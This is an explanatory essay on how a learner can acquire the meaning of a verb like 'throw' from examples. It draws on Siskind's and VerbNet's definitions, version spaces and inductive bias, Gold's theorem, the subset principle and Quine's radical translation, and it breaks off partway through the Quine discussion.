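# Learning verbs such as "throw" from examples: why examples underdetermine the concept and what a learner must assume

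## What is there to learn in a verb such as "throw"?

A verb such as "throw" names a kind of event. Someone who learns it from examples hears the word while watching particular events and has to work out which other events it applies to, such as throws by other people, of other things, or in other places. Children manage this in their first few years. Linguists have tried to describe what children end up knowing, psychologists have studied how they learn it, and computer scientists have built programs that attempt the same task. Philosophers, following W. V. Quine, have asked whether the task has a single right answer.

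The difficulty common to all this work is that an event has many parts and many true descriptions. A verb corresponds to one of those descriptions, and nothing in the event shows which one.

A woman in a park draws back her arm, swings it forward and lets go of a ball, which flies across the grass and lands by a fence. A bystander says "throw". To a learner who knows no English, the word could name the woman, the ball or the fence. Even if the learner has worked out that it names something that happens, it could mean the swing of the arm, the push the hand gives the ball, the release, the flight, or the result, in which the ball is by the fence and the woman no longer has it. These are all reasonable guesses, since English has separate words for several of them ("swing", "propel", "release", "fly", "land").

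When a woman throws a ball at a fence, "throw" covers the swing, the push, the ball's release and at least the start of its flight. It doesn't cover the woman, the ball or the fence, since a boy who hurls a shoe at a wall has also thrown something. The learner has to group the relevant aspects of a moving scene together and leave out everything else. *Preschool Children's Processing of Events during Verb Learning* (Childers, Warkentin and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "packaging problem", a term it takes from Gleitman and Gleitman.

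In the study of learning, an *instance* is a single event, described by the features a learner can register, such as who acted, what moved, and whether a hand touched it. A *positive example* is an instance labeled "throw", and a *negative example* is one labeled "not a throw". The *extension* of a concept is the set of all instances it applies to, very few of which any given learner will see. A *hypothesis* is a concept that the learner could adopt as the meaning of the word.

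After the scene in the park, the learner has one positive example. A hypothesis fits this example if its extension includes the event. "Throw" fits, but so do "propel", "let go of", "swing the arm" and "make something land near a fence". Evidence *underdetermines* a concept when it fits more than one hypothesis, and one example underdetermines it badly. More examples of throwing rule out only some of the rivals. Seeing a man throw a stone into a lake rules out "make something land near a fence", but no number of throws can rule out "propel", because every throw is also a propelling. A single kicked ball labeled "not a throw" would rule it out, but somebody has to supply the label.

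### Which event, and under which description

A learner can be unsure what a new word refers to and, separately, what it means. *Seeking Meaning* (Chen, Zhang and Yu, 2025) separates these problems using the example of a visitor to a foreign country who watches a mother and child with some toy animals. The mother repeats an unfamiliar word while she moves part of a toy dog. The visitor has to find the object or event that the word refers to, which Chen and colleagues call word-referent mapping. Even if the visitor knows that the word refers to what the mother is doing, it could mean touching the dog, holding it, moving in general, moving a part of a toy, or moving that part in one particular way. Choosing among these meanings is word-meaning mapping.

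Word-referent mapping is harder for verbs than for nouns, partly because actions are continuous and soon over. A ball is usually still there when the speaker has finished saying "ball". But the woman in the park picked the ball up before she threw it and walked off to fetch it afterwards, and the bystander may have spoken a second early or late. In an example from Chen and colleagues, someone reaches for an object, grabs it and lifts it, and a child who hears "pick" has to decide which part of that sequence the word refers to. They also cite an estimate that, in children's daily interactions, even concrete action verbs coincide with a visible event of the right kind only about half the time.

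Pointing or a slow-motion replay would clear up much of this, but neither would help with word-meaning mapping, because the competing meanings are all true of the same event. When one person runs after another, a speaker can say "chase" or "flee" depending on whose perspective the speaker takes, and a film of the event would look the same in both cases. Similarly, the woman in the park is throwing the ball, propelling it, letting go of it and getting rid of it at the same time.

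An experiment can easily test whether learners pick the right event for a verb without testing what they think the verb means. Chen and colleagues point out that in most studies of verb learning, the experimenter shows learners different events and checks whether they can pick the one that goes with the verb. A learner who believed that "throw" meant "propel" would still choose the woman throwing a ball rather than the woman clapping her hands, and the answer would be marked correct.

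### Five definitions and what else they cover

Even adult English speakers, who know what "throw" means, find it surprisingly hard to write down the concept that the learner is after. Siskind's MIT doctoral thesis in computer science, *Naive Physics, Event Perception, Lexical Semantics, and Language Acquisition* (1992), examines five published definitions of "throw", one from a dictionary and four from theorists of meaning. Siskind wanted a program that could describe the events in an animated film, so he read each definition as a procedure for detecting throws and asked what other events the procedure would detect.

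The Random House dictionary defines "throw" generally as "to propel or cast in any way", and then gives a more typical case, in which a person propels something from the hand with a sudden forward motion or by straightening the arm and wrist. Both descriptions cover rolling a bowling ball down a lane, which English speakers do not call throwing. Siskind observes that a sign in a bowling alley that read "Please do not throw balls down the alley" would not forbid bowling. Bowling differs from throwing because the lane supports the ball the whole way.

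The psychologist George Miller (1972) defined throwing as "to apply force by hand to cause to begin to travel through air". Siskind doubts that the words "through air" exclude rolling a bowling ball, because Miller also defined swimming as travelling "through water" and walking as travelling "on land by foot". Read alongside these definitions, "through air" names the medium in which something moves, and an object can move through air while supported, as a suitcase does when a traveller carries it across a station. Miller's definition mentions the hand but does not require it to take hold of the object and then let it go.

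In 1973, the artificial intelligence researcher Roger Schank defined verbs using a small set of primitive acts, including PROPEL, applying force to a thing, and PTRANS, changing its location. To throw Z *at* Y was to PROPEL Z in the direction of Y, and to throw Z *to* Y was to PTRANS Z to Y by PROPELling it. These formulas capture a real difference, since a ball thrown to a friend is supposed to arrive. But they don't mention a hand, so they also cover kicking a ball. Siskind adds that they cover bumping into an object and making it fall.

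The linguist Ray Jackendoff (1983) analysed the sentence "Beth threw the ball out the window" as

CAUSE(Beth, GO(ball, OUT(window)))

or, in words, Beth caused the ball to go out of the window. A reader pictures a ball in free flight, but the picture comes from the window. Take the window away and the general form is CAUSE(x, GO(y, z)): x causes y to go along path z. Jackendoff used the same form for a man putting a book on a table, and Siskind derives "John slid the cup from Mary to Bill" from it as well. A learner who had grasped this much about "throw" would have grasped that somebody makes something move, and could not yet tell throwing from sliding or putting.

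Steven Pinker's analysis (1989) distinguishes throwing from kicking and carrying only by a label. In his diagram for "Bob threw the box to Bill", Bob acts on the box, the effect is that the box goes to Bill, and a separate slot for the manner of the action contains the entry "throwing". This entry excludes kicks and carries, but it gives nobody a way to tell which events are throws. A program with no further instructions would have to ignore the slot, and the rest of the diagram also fits pushing and carrying. Pinker had a structure for "support" elsewhere in the same system (one thing acts on another and prevents it from going down) but, oddly, did not use it here.

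Definitions of other verbs also cover events that the verbs do not describe. Siskind found that Miller's definition of "drop", to cause to travel downward, covers gently setting a teacup on its saucer. Jackendoff's formula for "put" covers knocking a book off a shelf so that it lands on a table. Schank's diagram for "walk" shows a person changing location by moving the feet, which also describes running, hopping, skating and riding a bicycle.

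Jackendoff and Pinker were mainly interested in how a verb's meaning governs the sentences it can appear in, so Siskind arguably judged their definitions by a standard they had not set themselves. For their purpose, the difference between throwing and kicking matters little, because "Bob threw Bill the ball" and "Bob kicked Bill the ball" have the same structure. This is a fair defence of the formulas as grammar, but the formulas don't help a learner who has only the scene to go on and needs to know whether the next event is a throw.

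### Two intervals and a release

Siskind's own definition divides a throw into two stretches of time, *i* and *j*, with *j* beginning at the instant *i* ends. Person *x* throws object *y* when:

- during *i*, *x*'s hand moves, *y* moves, and the hand touches *y* and has hold of it (his primitive term for this is "attached");
- during *j*, the hand neither touches *y* nor has hold of it, *y* moves, and nothing supports *y*.

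Each of the earlier counterexamples now fails to satisfy at least one line. The lane supports the bowling ball, and the floor supports a box that slides after a push. A kick doesn't involve a hand. Someone who carries a suitcase never lets go of it, so there is no *j*.

Several of the conditions are redundant. A hand that holds an object also touches it, and if the hand moves, the object moves too. Siskind kept the repetition because a program's judgements about contact or support may be unreliable, and a second condition can make up for an error in the first. He also thought it would help stretch the definition to less typical cases. Some throws do not end in free flight but still involve a release in the middle of a movement, so a definition that lists the release separately still partly matches them.

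Even the condition "nothing supports *y*" needs refining. Siskind distinguishes three ways a thing can lack support: it can fall straight down, topple over, or slide down a slope. Falling certainly counts for throwing, and toppling seems to count as well, since a wrestler can throw an opponent to the floor. Sliding does not count. If someone lets go of an object and it slides away down a slope, they have not thrown it, although in one sense nothing is holding it in place. The definition uses a single word for support, so it cannot distinguish sliding from the other two cases.

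Siskind's definition does not require the hand to apply force to the object, or that force to make the object fly, though most people would mention both conditions early on. Siskind agreed that both belong to the meaning of "throw". He omitted them because he did not yet know how a program could perceive force or causation in a film, whereas he had a proposal for how it could perceive contact, attachment and support.

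Because of this omission, the definition also admits a new kind of non-throw. Suppose someone is walking with keys in hand and the keys slip out. The moving hand holds the keys, which move with it, until they slip free and move through the air with nothing underneath. This meets every condition in the definition, which doesn't require a push. But it is an accident and not a throw, because the walker didn't push the keys.

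Siskind offered his definition of "throw" as a description of the prototype, the kind of event that people think of first, and did not claim that it gave necessary and sufficient conditions. He called the attempt to draw a formal boundary around a word's meaning a "well-known philosophical quagmire". The only support he could promise for the definition was the success of a program that was still unfinished, and he said the other four theorists had no better support for theirs.

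Siskind's definitions also have a drawback in grammar. In Jackendoff's notation, a sentence is built by filling blanks, so "the cup" simply replaces *y*. Siskind shows that his own definitions do not combine in this way. In "John dropped the book on the floor", the words "on the floor" fill no blank in the definition of "drop". They add a third stretch of time, in which the floor touches the book and holds it up. "John leaned on the pole" is even more awkward. In terms of support, the pole is the agent, because it holds John up. Many linguists regard it as a universal rule that the agent of an action is the subject of the sentence, and that rule would make the pole the subject. Definitions suited to watching a scene are therefore a poor fit for building a sentence, and a learner of a verb eventually has to do both.

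The University of Colorado's dictionary entry *throw-v; 10 Senses* shows how far usage extends beyond the prototype. The first example of its first sense, delinquents who threw a brick through a school window, fits Siskind's definition exactly. The same sense covers a horse that reared and threw its rider into the bushes and an earthquake that threw people onto the floor, though neither has hands. It also includes throwing a punch, where nothing leaves the arm, and a woman who almost threw herself at a man, where the thrower and the thing thrown are the same.

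All this may not be one concept. The University of Colorado entry lists five corresponding senses in WordNet, a widely used lexical database of English. People who compile such resources disagree on how many meanings there are to learn, so a few scenes in a park are unlikely to settle the question for a learner.

### "Throw" among its neighbours in VerbNet

The definitions so far each try to isolate one verb. Another approach is to group verbs that behave alike and describe what they share. VerbNet, a lexicon of about 5,200 English verbs, does this, and its entry for throwing is *throw-17.1*. Its groups largely follow the linguist Beth Levin's 1993 classification. According to *Semantic Representations for NLP Using VerbNet and the Generative Lexicon*, that classification groups verbs that are similar in meaning and also allow the same changes of sentence pattern, such as from "threw the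 ball to John" to "threw John the ball".

VerbNet represents "Steve tossed the ball" as two sub-events, E0 and E1. During E0 the agent (Steve) exerts force on the theme (the ball), and at the end of E0 the two are in contact. During E1 the theme moves and the agent does not touch it. The agent causes E1. E0 "meets" E1, which means that E1 begins exactly when E0 ends. When the sentence names a destination, as in "Steve tossed the ball to the garden", the entry adds conditions on where the theme starts and finishes.

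Like Siskind's definition, the VerbNet entry has two periods joined end to end, with contact in the earlier period and free movement in the later one. But VerbNet includes the force and causation that Siskind had to leave out, and omits the hand, the grasp and the lack of support that he included. Rolling a bowling ball and kicking a football both meet every condition in the entry.

For kicking, at least, this is intended, because "kick" belongs to the class. It is in the same innermost group as "throw", along with "catapult", "launch", "tip" and "toss". The whole class has 34 members, including "bat", "hit", "nudge" and "shove". *Semantic Representations for NLP Using VerbNet and the Generative Lexicon* explains that a class's representation has to hold for its member verbs as a group, so the more varied the members are, the less specific it can be about any one of them. The class that contains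 "put" and "place" is fairly uniform and has a precise entry. The entry for the class that contains "dry", "gentrify", "renew" and "whiten" specifies little more than that an agent does something and a thing enters a state it was not in before.

A verb can also belong to more than one class. VerbNet lists "kick", "hit" and "bash" in its class for hitting as well as its class for throwing. This seems right, because one can kick a door without sending it anywhere. A reader can therefore learn from the throwing class that kicking can be used to send things off, but not what kicking is.

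Even so, VerbNet's entry does not quite fit all its members. It requires the agent to touch the theme, but a batter who hits a ball touches only the bat. The entry also covers "The proposal throws the House's work into chaos", but for this pattern it includes only the exertion of force, without contact or movement. This version of the entry dates from 2018, and in it the agent directly causes the movement. *Semantic Representations for NLP Using VerbNet and the Generative Lexicon* sets out a newer notation in which the agent's action causes the movement. This is closer to how people ordinarily explain a throw, in which the swing of the arm sends the ball off.

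Applying three of the formulas to the same six events makes the differences easier to see. The usage column shows what an English speaker would ordinarily say.

| Event | Do English speakers say "throw"? | Jackendoff: CAUSE(x, GO(y, z)) | VerbNet: force, contact, then movement without contact | Siskind: moving grasp, then unsupported movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball overarm | yes | fits | fits | fits |
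| Rolling a bowling ball down a lane | no | fits | fits | does not fit |
| Kicking a ball into a goal | no | fits | fits | does not fit |
| Carrying a box across a room | no | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| Losing one's keys from the hand while walking | no | doubtful | doubtful | fits |
| A horse throwing its rider | yes | fits | fits | does not fit |

None of the formulas matches the usage column. Adding VerbNet's force and causation to Siskind's definition would fix the case of the keys, and replacing "hand" with "body" would include the horse, but also a player who traps a ball between both feet and flicks it over an opponent's head. English speakers might well hesitate to call that a throw. If so, no definition with a sharp boundary could match their usage, and the extension a learner is supposed to arrive at is itself vague at its edges.

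### Other languages draw the lines elsewhere

The discussion so far covers only one English word, and a learner might still get more from the scene than the definitions suggest. Perhaps events come in natural kinds that any human observer can see, so that a learner only has to attach the local label to a kind. If so, languages should have much the same verbs, covering much the same events.

Linguists have tested this with events of cutting and breaking, in a project that Majid, Bowerman and colleagues introduce in *The semantic categories of cutting and breaking events*. These events suit the test because people everywhere cut and break things, and because theorists had already relied on such verbs in their accounts of meaning. *Event Categorization in Language and Cognition*, which presents results from this work at the Max Planck Institute, concludes that how languages categorise these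 events is "constrained, but by no means universal". The languages order the events along the same underlying dimensions, but differ strikingly in how many categories they distinguish and where they put the boundaries.

Even closely related languages can divide actions among verbs differently. English uses *cut* for cutting bread with a knife and paper with scissors, while Dutch uses *snijden* for the knife and *knippen* for the scissors. Suppose a child learning English and a child learning Dutch watch the same person cut a sheet of paper with scissors while a parent supplies the verb. Only the English learner should extend the new word to cutting a loaf with a knife. The right hypothesis about the verb's meaning therefore differs between the children, even though they saw the same example.

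If verbs across languages distinguish events along similar dimensions, a learner who attends to those dimensions, and ignores the colour of the paper, will waste less time on hypotheses that no language uses. But these dimensions do not determine where along them a particular verb stops applying. The child has to learn that from how people around it talk, which takes more than one scene.

Throwing shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Ryzhova, in *Typology and Lexicography*, compares the Russian verb *brosit'* with the Serbian *baciti* and finds that Russian speakers extend their verb further from prototypical throwing. Russians, for instance, use *brosit'* for giving up smoking. The two languages also differ in the constructions they use for throwing something to a target. These differences arise even though the languages are closely related and the two verbs translate each other, which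 makes them strong candidates for sharing a concept. A learner of either language who had only watched people throw balls could not know how far the verb's meaning extends.

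## How many concepts fit the same examples?

The number of meanings a scene leaves open depends on how many the learner could have considered. The *hypothesis space* is the set of hypotheses a learner can represent. Each labeled example rules some of them out, and the hypotheses that agree with every example so far make up the *version space*. The term comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In *Version Spaces* (1977), he described a method for finding every rule that fits a set of positive and negative examples by deleting the rules that conflict with each new one. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

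If only one hypothesis is left, the learner can classify every possible event. If several are left, the learner can still classify a new event when all of them classify it the same way, but has difficulty when they classify it differently.

### Five features and 32 instances

Suppose a learner registers only five things about an event, loosely borrowed from the definitions of "throw" in Siskind's thesis and VerbNet. Each is either true or false:

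- a person acts;
- an object moves;
- something propels the object;
- the object separates from the hand, or from whatever else was holding or pushing it;
- the object flies unsupported.

Five yes/no features allow 2^5 = 32 different instances. The woman who throws a ball in the park and the boy who hurls a shoe at a wall both have all five features, so for this learner they are the same instance.

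If we treat a concept as just the set of instances it covers, each of the 32 instances can be in the set or out of it, which gives 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 possible concepts. David Poole and Alan Mackworth give the general formula in *Limitations*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook: *m* yes/no features allow 2^*m* instances and 2^(2^*m*) ways of sorting them into members and non-members. A sixth feature would double the number of instances to 64 and raise the number of concepts to about 18 quintillion.

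Most of these concepts are arbitrary collections that nobody would want a word for. A learner might consider only *conjunctions*, which are lists of requirements that must all hold, such as "something propels the object and it flies unsupported". A conjunction can require a yes for a given feature, require a no, or ignore the feature. With three options for each of five features, there are 3^5 = 243 conjunctions, or about one in every 17.7 million of the possible concepts. (A 244th hypothesis, that the word applies to nothing, drops out with the first throw.)

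Mitchell uses conjunctions in the same way in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his 1997 textbook. His learner has to work out on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his favorite water sport. Six features of the weather and water allow 96 kinds of day and 973 hypotheses, including the one that he never enjoys it.

Now the learner of "throw" sees five labeled scenes. The last two columns show how many hypotheses remain after each scene, first for a learner that considers only conjunctions and then for one that considers any set of instances.

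| Scene | Person acts | Object moves | Something propels it | It separates | It flies unsupported | Label | Conjunctions left | Sets of any kind left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any example | | | | | | | 243 | 4,294,967,296 |
| A woman throws a ball | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | throw | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |
| A pitching machine throws a ball | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | throw | 16 | 1,073,741,824 |
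| A man pushes a box across a floor | yes | yes | yes | no | no | not a throw | 12 | 536,870,912 |
| A woman bowls a ball down a lane | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | not a throw | 8 | 268,435,456 |
| A child drops a ball | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | not a throw | 4 | 134,217,728 |

All five features of the woman's throw are yes, so it rules out every conjunction that requires a no for any feature. Each remaining conjunction either requires a yes for a feature or ignores it, which gives 2^5 = 32 conjunctions. The pitching machine works without a person, so the concept can't require one, and 16 conjunctions remain.

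The push has the movement and the propelling but neither the separation nor the flight. To exclude it, a conjunction must require at least one of those two, which rules out the four of the 16 that require neither. The bowled ball lacks only unsupported flight, so a conjunction must require flight to exclude it, and eight do. The dropped ball lacks only the propelling, so the conjunction must require that too.

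The four remaining hypotheses all require that something propels the object and that the object flies unsupported. They differ in whether they also require it to move, to separate from the hand, both or neither. They can therefore disagree only about an object that flies unsupported after something propels it, but stays still or does not separate from the hand. Six of the 32 instances fit that description, but none of them can happen, so the four hypotheses give the same answer for every event the learner could encounter.

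A program can keep track of the survivors without listing them all. Mitchell's method stores only the most specific and most general members of the version space. Here the most specific member has all four requirements, the most general has two, and every other survivor lies between them. With millions of conjunctions, the storage saved would matter a good deal.

### Why a learner that allows every concept cannot generalize

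The unrestricted learner saw the same five scenes and still has 134,217,728 hypotheses. The obvious remedy is to show it more scenes, but Mitchell published an argument in 1980 that this can't work. Suppose that every set of instances is an allowed concept, and that nobody has yet labeled some instance *x*. Then:

1. Take any hypothesis *h* in the version space.
2. Make a second hypothesis, *h′*, that differs from *h* only on *x*. If *h* includes *x*, *h′* leaves it out, and if *h* leaves it out, *h′* includes it.
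3. *h′* is also a set of instances, so it belongs to the hypothesis space.
4. *h′* agrees with *h* on every labeled example, since *x* is not one of them. So *h′* belongs to the version space as well.
5. Making the same change to *h′* gives back *h*. The whole version space therefore divides into pairs, and in each pair one hypothesis includes *x* and the other does not.

Exactly half of the surviving hypotheses classify any given unlabeled instance as a throw, whichever examples the learner has seen. For example, if a pitching machine rolls a ball along the ground, this counts as a throw under 67,108,864 hypotheses and not under the other 67,108,864.

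A concept can also be written as a row of 32 ones and zeros, one for each instance. Five labels fix five entries and leave the other 27 unconstrained. A sixth label halves the version space, but the remaining hypotheses are still evenly split on each of the other 26 instances. After 31 labels, two concepts remain, and they disagree about the last instance. The learner only ever has a lookup table of the instances it has seen and their labels, which gives it no basis for predicting the rest.

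Step 3 does not always work if the learner considers only conjunctions. For example, adding the pitching machine's rolling ball to the instances covered by "something propels the object and it flies unsupported" produces a set that no list of requirements picks out, so the original hypothesis has no partner. All four surviving conjunctions exclude the rolling ball, so the learner correctly concludes that it is not a throw without having seen anything like it labeled. In total, the four agree on 21 instances that were not among the examples.

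All 21 happen to be non-throws. The learner can recognize a shoe in flight as a throw because the feature list leaves out the kind of object, and the conjunctions add nothing to this. If the learner had registered "it is a ball" as a sixth feature, the boy's shoe would have been a new instance, and a lookup table would have had no entry for it.

A learner could keep all four billion hypotheses and break the tie by giving more weight to the simpler ones, but the examples don't favor simpler hypotheses, so that preference has to come from somewhere else. An *inductive bias* is anything other than agreement with the examples that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another. Mitchell concluded that a learner without one cannot generalize at all, and the later "no-free-lunch" theorems establish a similar result about average performance over all possible concepts. A bias can consist of weights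 or of a limit on what the learner can represent. For learners with the second kind, *Supervised Machine Learning*, another part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, says that the hypothesis space imposes the bias.

### What the restriction costs

The learner restricted to conjunctions did well because a conjunction happened to fit the labels. In English usage, one doesn't always fit. People also throw punches, and a punch has the same description here as a push, because a person propels the fist, which moves but never separates or flies unsupported. Suppose a learner hears "throw" used for a ball and for a punch, and hears that bowling is not throwing. Any conjunction that covers both the throw and the punch can require only a person, movement and propelling. Bowling has all three, so the version space is empty, and the learner has to look for two meanings or give up on conjunctions.

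An unrestricted learner could represent the concept "throws and punches but not bowling", but it couldn't use the examples to classify a new event.

Kicking causes a different problem. A kicked ball separates from the foot and flies, so it gets five yeses, the same as the woman's throw. If somebody labels the kick "not a throw", no hypothesis in either space can fit both examples, because the same five answers would have to be both in the concept and out of it. Adding another feature, such as whether a hand grips the object, solves this.

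However, adding features can also increase the number of conjunctions that fit the examples. Suppose the learner also notices whether it is daytime, and all five scenes take place in daylight. Each of the four surviving conjunctions now has two versions, one that requires daylight and one that ignores it, so there are eight. Any further feature present in all five scenes, such as a spectator or dry weather, doubles the number again. Ten such features would leave 4,096 conjunctions, and 20 would leave more than four million. The original four differed only on impossible scenes, but half of the larger set would not count throwing a ball at night as throwing.

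A feature causes more trouble when it happens to distinguish a negative example from the throws. If the bowling took place indoors and the other four scenes outdoors, "outdoors" would be another way to exclude the bowled ball. Adding this feature to the original five would raise the number of conjunctions that fit the examples to ten. The two extra ones do not require unsupported flight, and both would accept a ball bowled across a lawn. A teacher who wants the learner to notice the missing flight would do better to show a ball bowled outside.

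A real scene has far more than five features, and most of them don't vary much from one afternoon in the park to the next. So even a learner restricted to conjunctions will have a large version space, unless it ignores most features or someone chooses its examples carefully.

### Learning from throws alone

Three of the five labels in the table were negative. Without them, the number of concepts that fit would never have fallen below 16, because every later throw has the same four features as the first two. The 16 include "propel", which is true of every throw, and the conjunction with no requirements, under which every event is a throw.

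Further examples can correct a guess that is too narrow. If a learner thinks that only people throw, an example of a pitching machine throwing a ball will show that this is wrong.

So it is safer to start with a narrow hypothesis. Mitchell's chapter describes a procedure called Find-S, which uses only positive examples. It begins with the most specific hypothesis and drops a requirement only when an example violates it. After the woman's throw, Find-S requires all five features. After the pitching machine's throw, it requires only movement, propelling, separation and unsupported flight. This hypothesis is already one of the four that fit all five labels.

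*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* explains that Find-S can safely ignore negative examples if the hypothesis space contains the target concept and the labels are correct. Under those conditions, the target covers everything that the current guess covers. Since the target never covers a negative example, the guess doesn't either. Even then, Find-S doesn't determine whether its guess is the target or just one of many hypotheses that fit the examples.

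The condition that labels be correct is hard to meet for verbs. Suppose the bystander in the park speaks too early, and the learner attaches "throw" to the woman picking up the ball. A person acts and the ball moves, but nothing propels it, and it neither leaves the hand nor flies. After this example and the two throws, Find-S keeps only the requirement that an object moves, and it can never restore the others. The estimate in Chen and colleagues suggests that speakers often say a verb when the event it names isn't happening, so a child who learned this way would soon have a very broad idea of throwing.

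### Gold's theorem

With 32 possible instances, a learner could wait until it had seen every kind of throw. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what happens when the possibilities are infinite. He was studying how languages are learned and treated a language as a set of sentences, but his reasoning applies to any set, including a concept treated as a set of instances. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) explains the result and the many ways people have misread it.

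Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from the target language. They can come in any order and repeat, as long as every sentence of the language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It *identifies the language in the limit* if, after finitely many sentences, it guesses correctly and never changes its guess, although it need not detect that it has finished. To learn a class of languages, a learner must do this for every language in the class and every permitted sequence. Gold proved that no learner can learn any class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

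Johnson shows that a weaker assumption is enough for the proof. The class only has to contain an infinite sequence of languages, each a proper subset of the next, and the union of all the languages in that sequence.

If throws are measured in whole meters, "throw" might mean "throw at most 1 meter", "throw at most 2 meters" and so on, or "throw any distance". Suppose a learner could learn any of these meanings from examples. A teacher shows it 1-meter throws until it guesses "at most 1 meter", which it must eventually do because that could be the meaning. The teacher then adds 2-meter throws until it guesses "at most 2 meters", then 3-meter throws, and so on forever. Every distance eventually appears, so this is a legitimate sequence of examples for "any distance", but the learner never stops changing its guess. If it had instead stopped at "any distance" along the way, the teacher could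 have kept all later throws within the current limit, and no example would have corrected it.

Negative examples remove this obstacle. If the learner also receives sentences labeled as not belonging to the language, it can identify a far larger class of languages, including all those in the usual hierarchy of formal grammars up to the context-sensitive ones. Gold's own theorem for positive examples assumes that an algorithm can generate the sequence of examples and that the learner answers with a program that lists the language's sentences. But if the sequence comes from a more limited kind of algorithm, called primitive recursive, and the learner answers with such a listing program, even the largest class that Gold considered becomes learnable. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of this exception.

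Under the theorem, a class of languages can be infinite or complex and still be learnable. The class of all finite languages is infinite, but a learner can identify any of them by always guessing the smallest language that fits. An infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence is easier still, because one example identifies the language. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the general condition for learning from positive examples in any order. Each language L in the class must contain a finite set of sentences that is not wholly contained in any language in the class that is a proper subset of L. "Throw any distance" has no such set. Any finite set of throws has a longest one, of *n* meters say, and the narrower concept "throw at most *n* meters" covers the whole set.

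Verb meanings do nest, since all throwing is propelling and all propelling is making something move. But these chains are short, and Angluin's condition always holds for a finite hypothesis space. Gold's theorem is therefore a problem for a learner of "throw" only if the learner seriously considers infinite families of meanings, such as the distance limits.

Johnson doubts that psychologists can learn much from Gold's theorem, even about grammar. The theorem's definition of learning requires success on every possible sequence of examples, while a child needs to succeed only on the normal ones. The definition also has no time limit, while children learn their language within a few years, after about 4,280,000 sentences by one estimate he cites. He compares the theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which proves that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic but doesn't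 hinder people who build calculators. Similarly, Gold's theorem may well limit children only in circumstances that never arise.

This seems right, although his argument about deadlines also shows how little a guarantee over all sequences of examples could offer. Suppose a learner must decide between "throw" and "propel" within *n* examples, and all *n* are throws. The examples fit both concepts, so whichever one the learner guesses, the word could mean the other. With even two overlapping concepts, any learner with a deadline can guess wrong, unless something limits which examples it will meet.

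### The subset principle

Linguists later drew a rule called the *subset principle* from this kind of reasoning. When the examples fit both a smaller concept and a larger one that contains it, the learner should guess the smaller and move to the larger only when an example requires it. The Find-S algorithm follows this rule for conjunctions.

The principle is the only protection against guessing too broadly if the rival hypotheses are nested, as "throw" is within "propel", and the learner is *conservative*, meaning that it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. If the hypotheses merely overlap, each covers some instances that the other doesn't, so a positive example can correct a learner that guesses the wrong one. A learner that isn't conservative might notice that it has seen hundreds of kicks and never heard anyone call them throws, and narrow its guess from "propel".

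Some philosophers have proposed that children use indirect evidence of this kind, and Johnson agrees that it could help a learner correct an overly broad guess. Gold's theorem still applies, because it covers every possible learner, including those that keep track of what they have not heard. But such evidence could be enough to choose between "throw" and "propel", since that choice involves no endless chain.

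How well the subset principle works also depends on the hypothesis space. Among conjunctions, the smallest hypothesis that fits both the woman's throw and the pitching machine's is a reasonable approximation to "throw". If every set of instances is allowed, the smallest one that fits is just the set of instances the learner has already seen, so the principle produces the same lookup table as before.

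## Is this the problem Quine described?

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working on a language that no outsider has translated, with no interpreter or related language to help. He called this task *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. The visitor in Chen and colleagues' example, who watches a mother and child play with toy animals, is in much the same position, and so is anyone who learns "throw" by watching throws.

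But Quine claimed more than that a few examples can fit several concepts. He argued that two conflicting translations could both fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and that there would then be no fact about which was right. This *indeterminacy* of translation matters much less to a learner of "throw" than the shortage of examples does.

### What the linguist can find out by asking

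Suppose the language has separate words for animals, white things and rabbits. People volunteer one word at a time, so when someone uses the word for "rabbit", that doesn't show whether the word for "animal" would also have been true. The learner of "throw" had the same problem with "propel". Quine's linguist solves it by saying the words himself, in situations he chooses, and noting whether people agree.

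The linguist first has to work out which response means yes. Quine suggests that he repeat people's remarks back to them, since they will probably agree with what they have just said. He can then collect positive and negative examples of any word.

Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence to capture everything one could learn from such questions. A stimulation is a short stretch of whatever reaches a speaker's senses, such as a changing pattern of light on the eyes. It belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" if there is some earlier stimulation after which the speaker would answer no to "Gavagai?", and the new stimulation would change the answer to yes. The negative stimulus meaning is defined the same way with yes and no exchanged, and the stimulus meaning is the pair.

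The definition concerns what a speaker *would* say, so it covers scenes that nobody ever sees. For the learner with five features, the equivalent would be all the information that labels can provide, which is a label for each of the 32 instances except any the speaker couldn't label.

Even a complete stimulus meaning for "Gavagai" can include situations in which speakers have no clear view of a rabbit. Quine imagines a fly that lives near rabbits and can be recognized from a distance by local people. They might say yes to "Gavagai?" after a poor glimpse of something in the grass and a good view of the fly. Similarly, baseball fans might say yes to "Throw?" when they see only a catcher raise his glove. Quine doubted that any test could separate what a whole community knows about rabbits from what its word for them means.

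### Throws, throw stages and throw parts

Suppose the linguist finds that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. He can translate one sentence as the other, but he still does not know what the word "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to rabbits, to *rabbit stages* (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or to *undetached rabbit parts*, such as an ear still attached to the rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are a rabbit stage and some undetached rabbit parts. People would therefore say yes and no in the same situations, whichever of these the word referred to.

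Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at one of its parts. The linguist could try to rule out parts by pointing first to the ear and then to the foot and asking, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" But he has to ask in the local language, so he must already have translated its word for "same". If he translated it as "belongs to the same animal as", he should expect a yes even if "gavagai" refers to undetached parts.

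Quine used the term *analytical hypotheses* for the linguist's decisions about how to divide sentences into words and match those words with English ones. The problem is that a change in one of these hypotheses can make up for a change in another.

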